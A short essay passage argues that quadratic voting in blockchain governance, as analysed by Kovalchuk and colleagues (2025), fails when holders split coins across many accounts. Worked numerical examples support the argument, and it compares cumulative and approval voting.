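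Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, they prove that taking the square root of each holding moves influence from the largest holders to the smallest. If five people hold 64, 25, 9, 1 and 1 coins, the largest holder's share of the votes falls from 64 percent to 44 percent, and everyone else's rises. But the proof assumes that each person has one account. If the largest holder puts one coin in each of 64 accounts and the others do nothing, she has 86 percent of the votes.

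Kovalchuk and colleagues acknowledge that holders can gain votes by splitting their coins across accounts when voters divide their votes among several proposals. They say this doesn't happen when an account can give every proposal the full square root of its coins, as in approval voting. That can't be right if holders are free to open new accounts. A holder with four coins in one account can give each proposal two votes, but with one coin in each of four accounts, she can give each proposal four.

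Cumulative voting and ordinary approval voting don't have this problem, because a coin has the same weight in any account. A city could use quadratic voting with an electoral roll, which ensures that each resident has only one budget. A blockchain would need some way to check that each account belongs to a different person. The other options Circle lists include making voters lock up their coins for a time and giving more weight to coins held longer, but neither would stop an owner from splitting her coins well before the vote.
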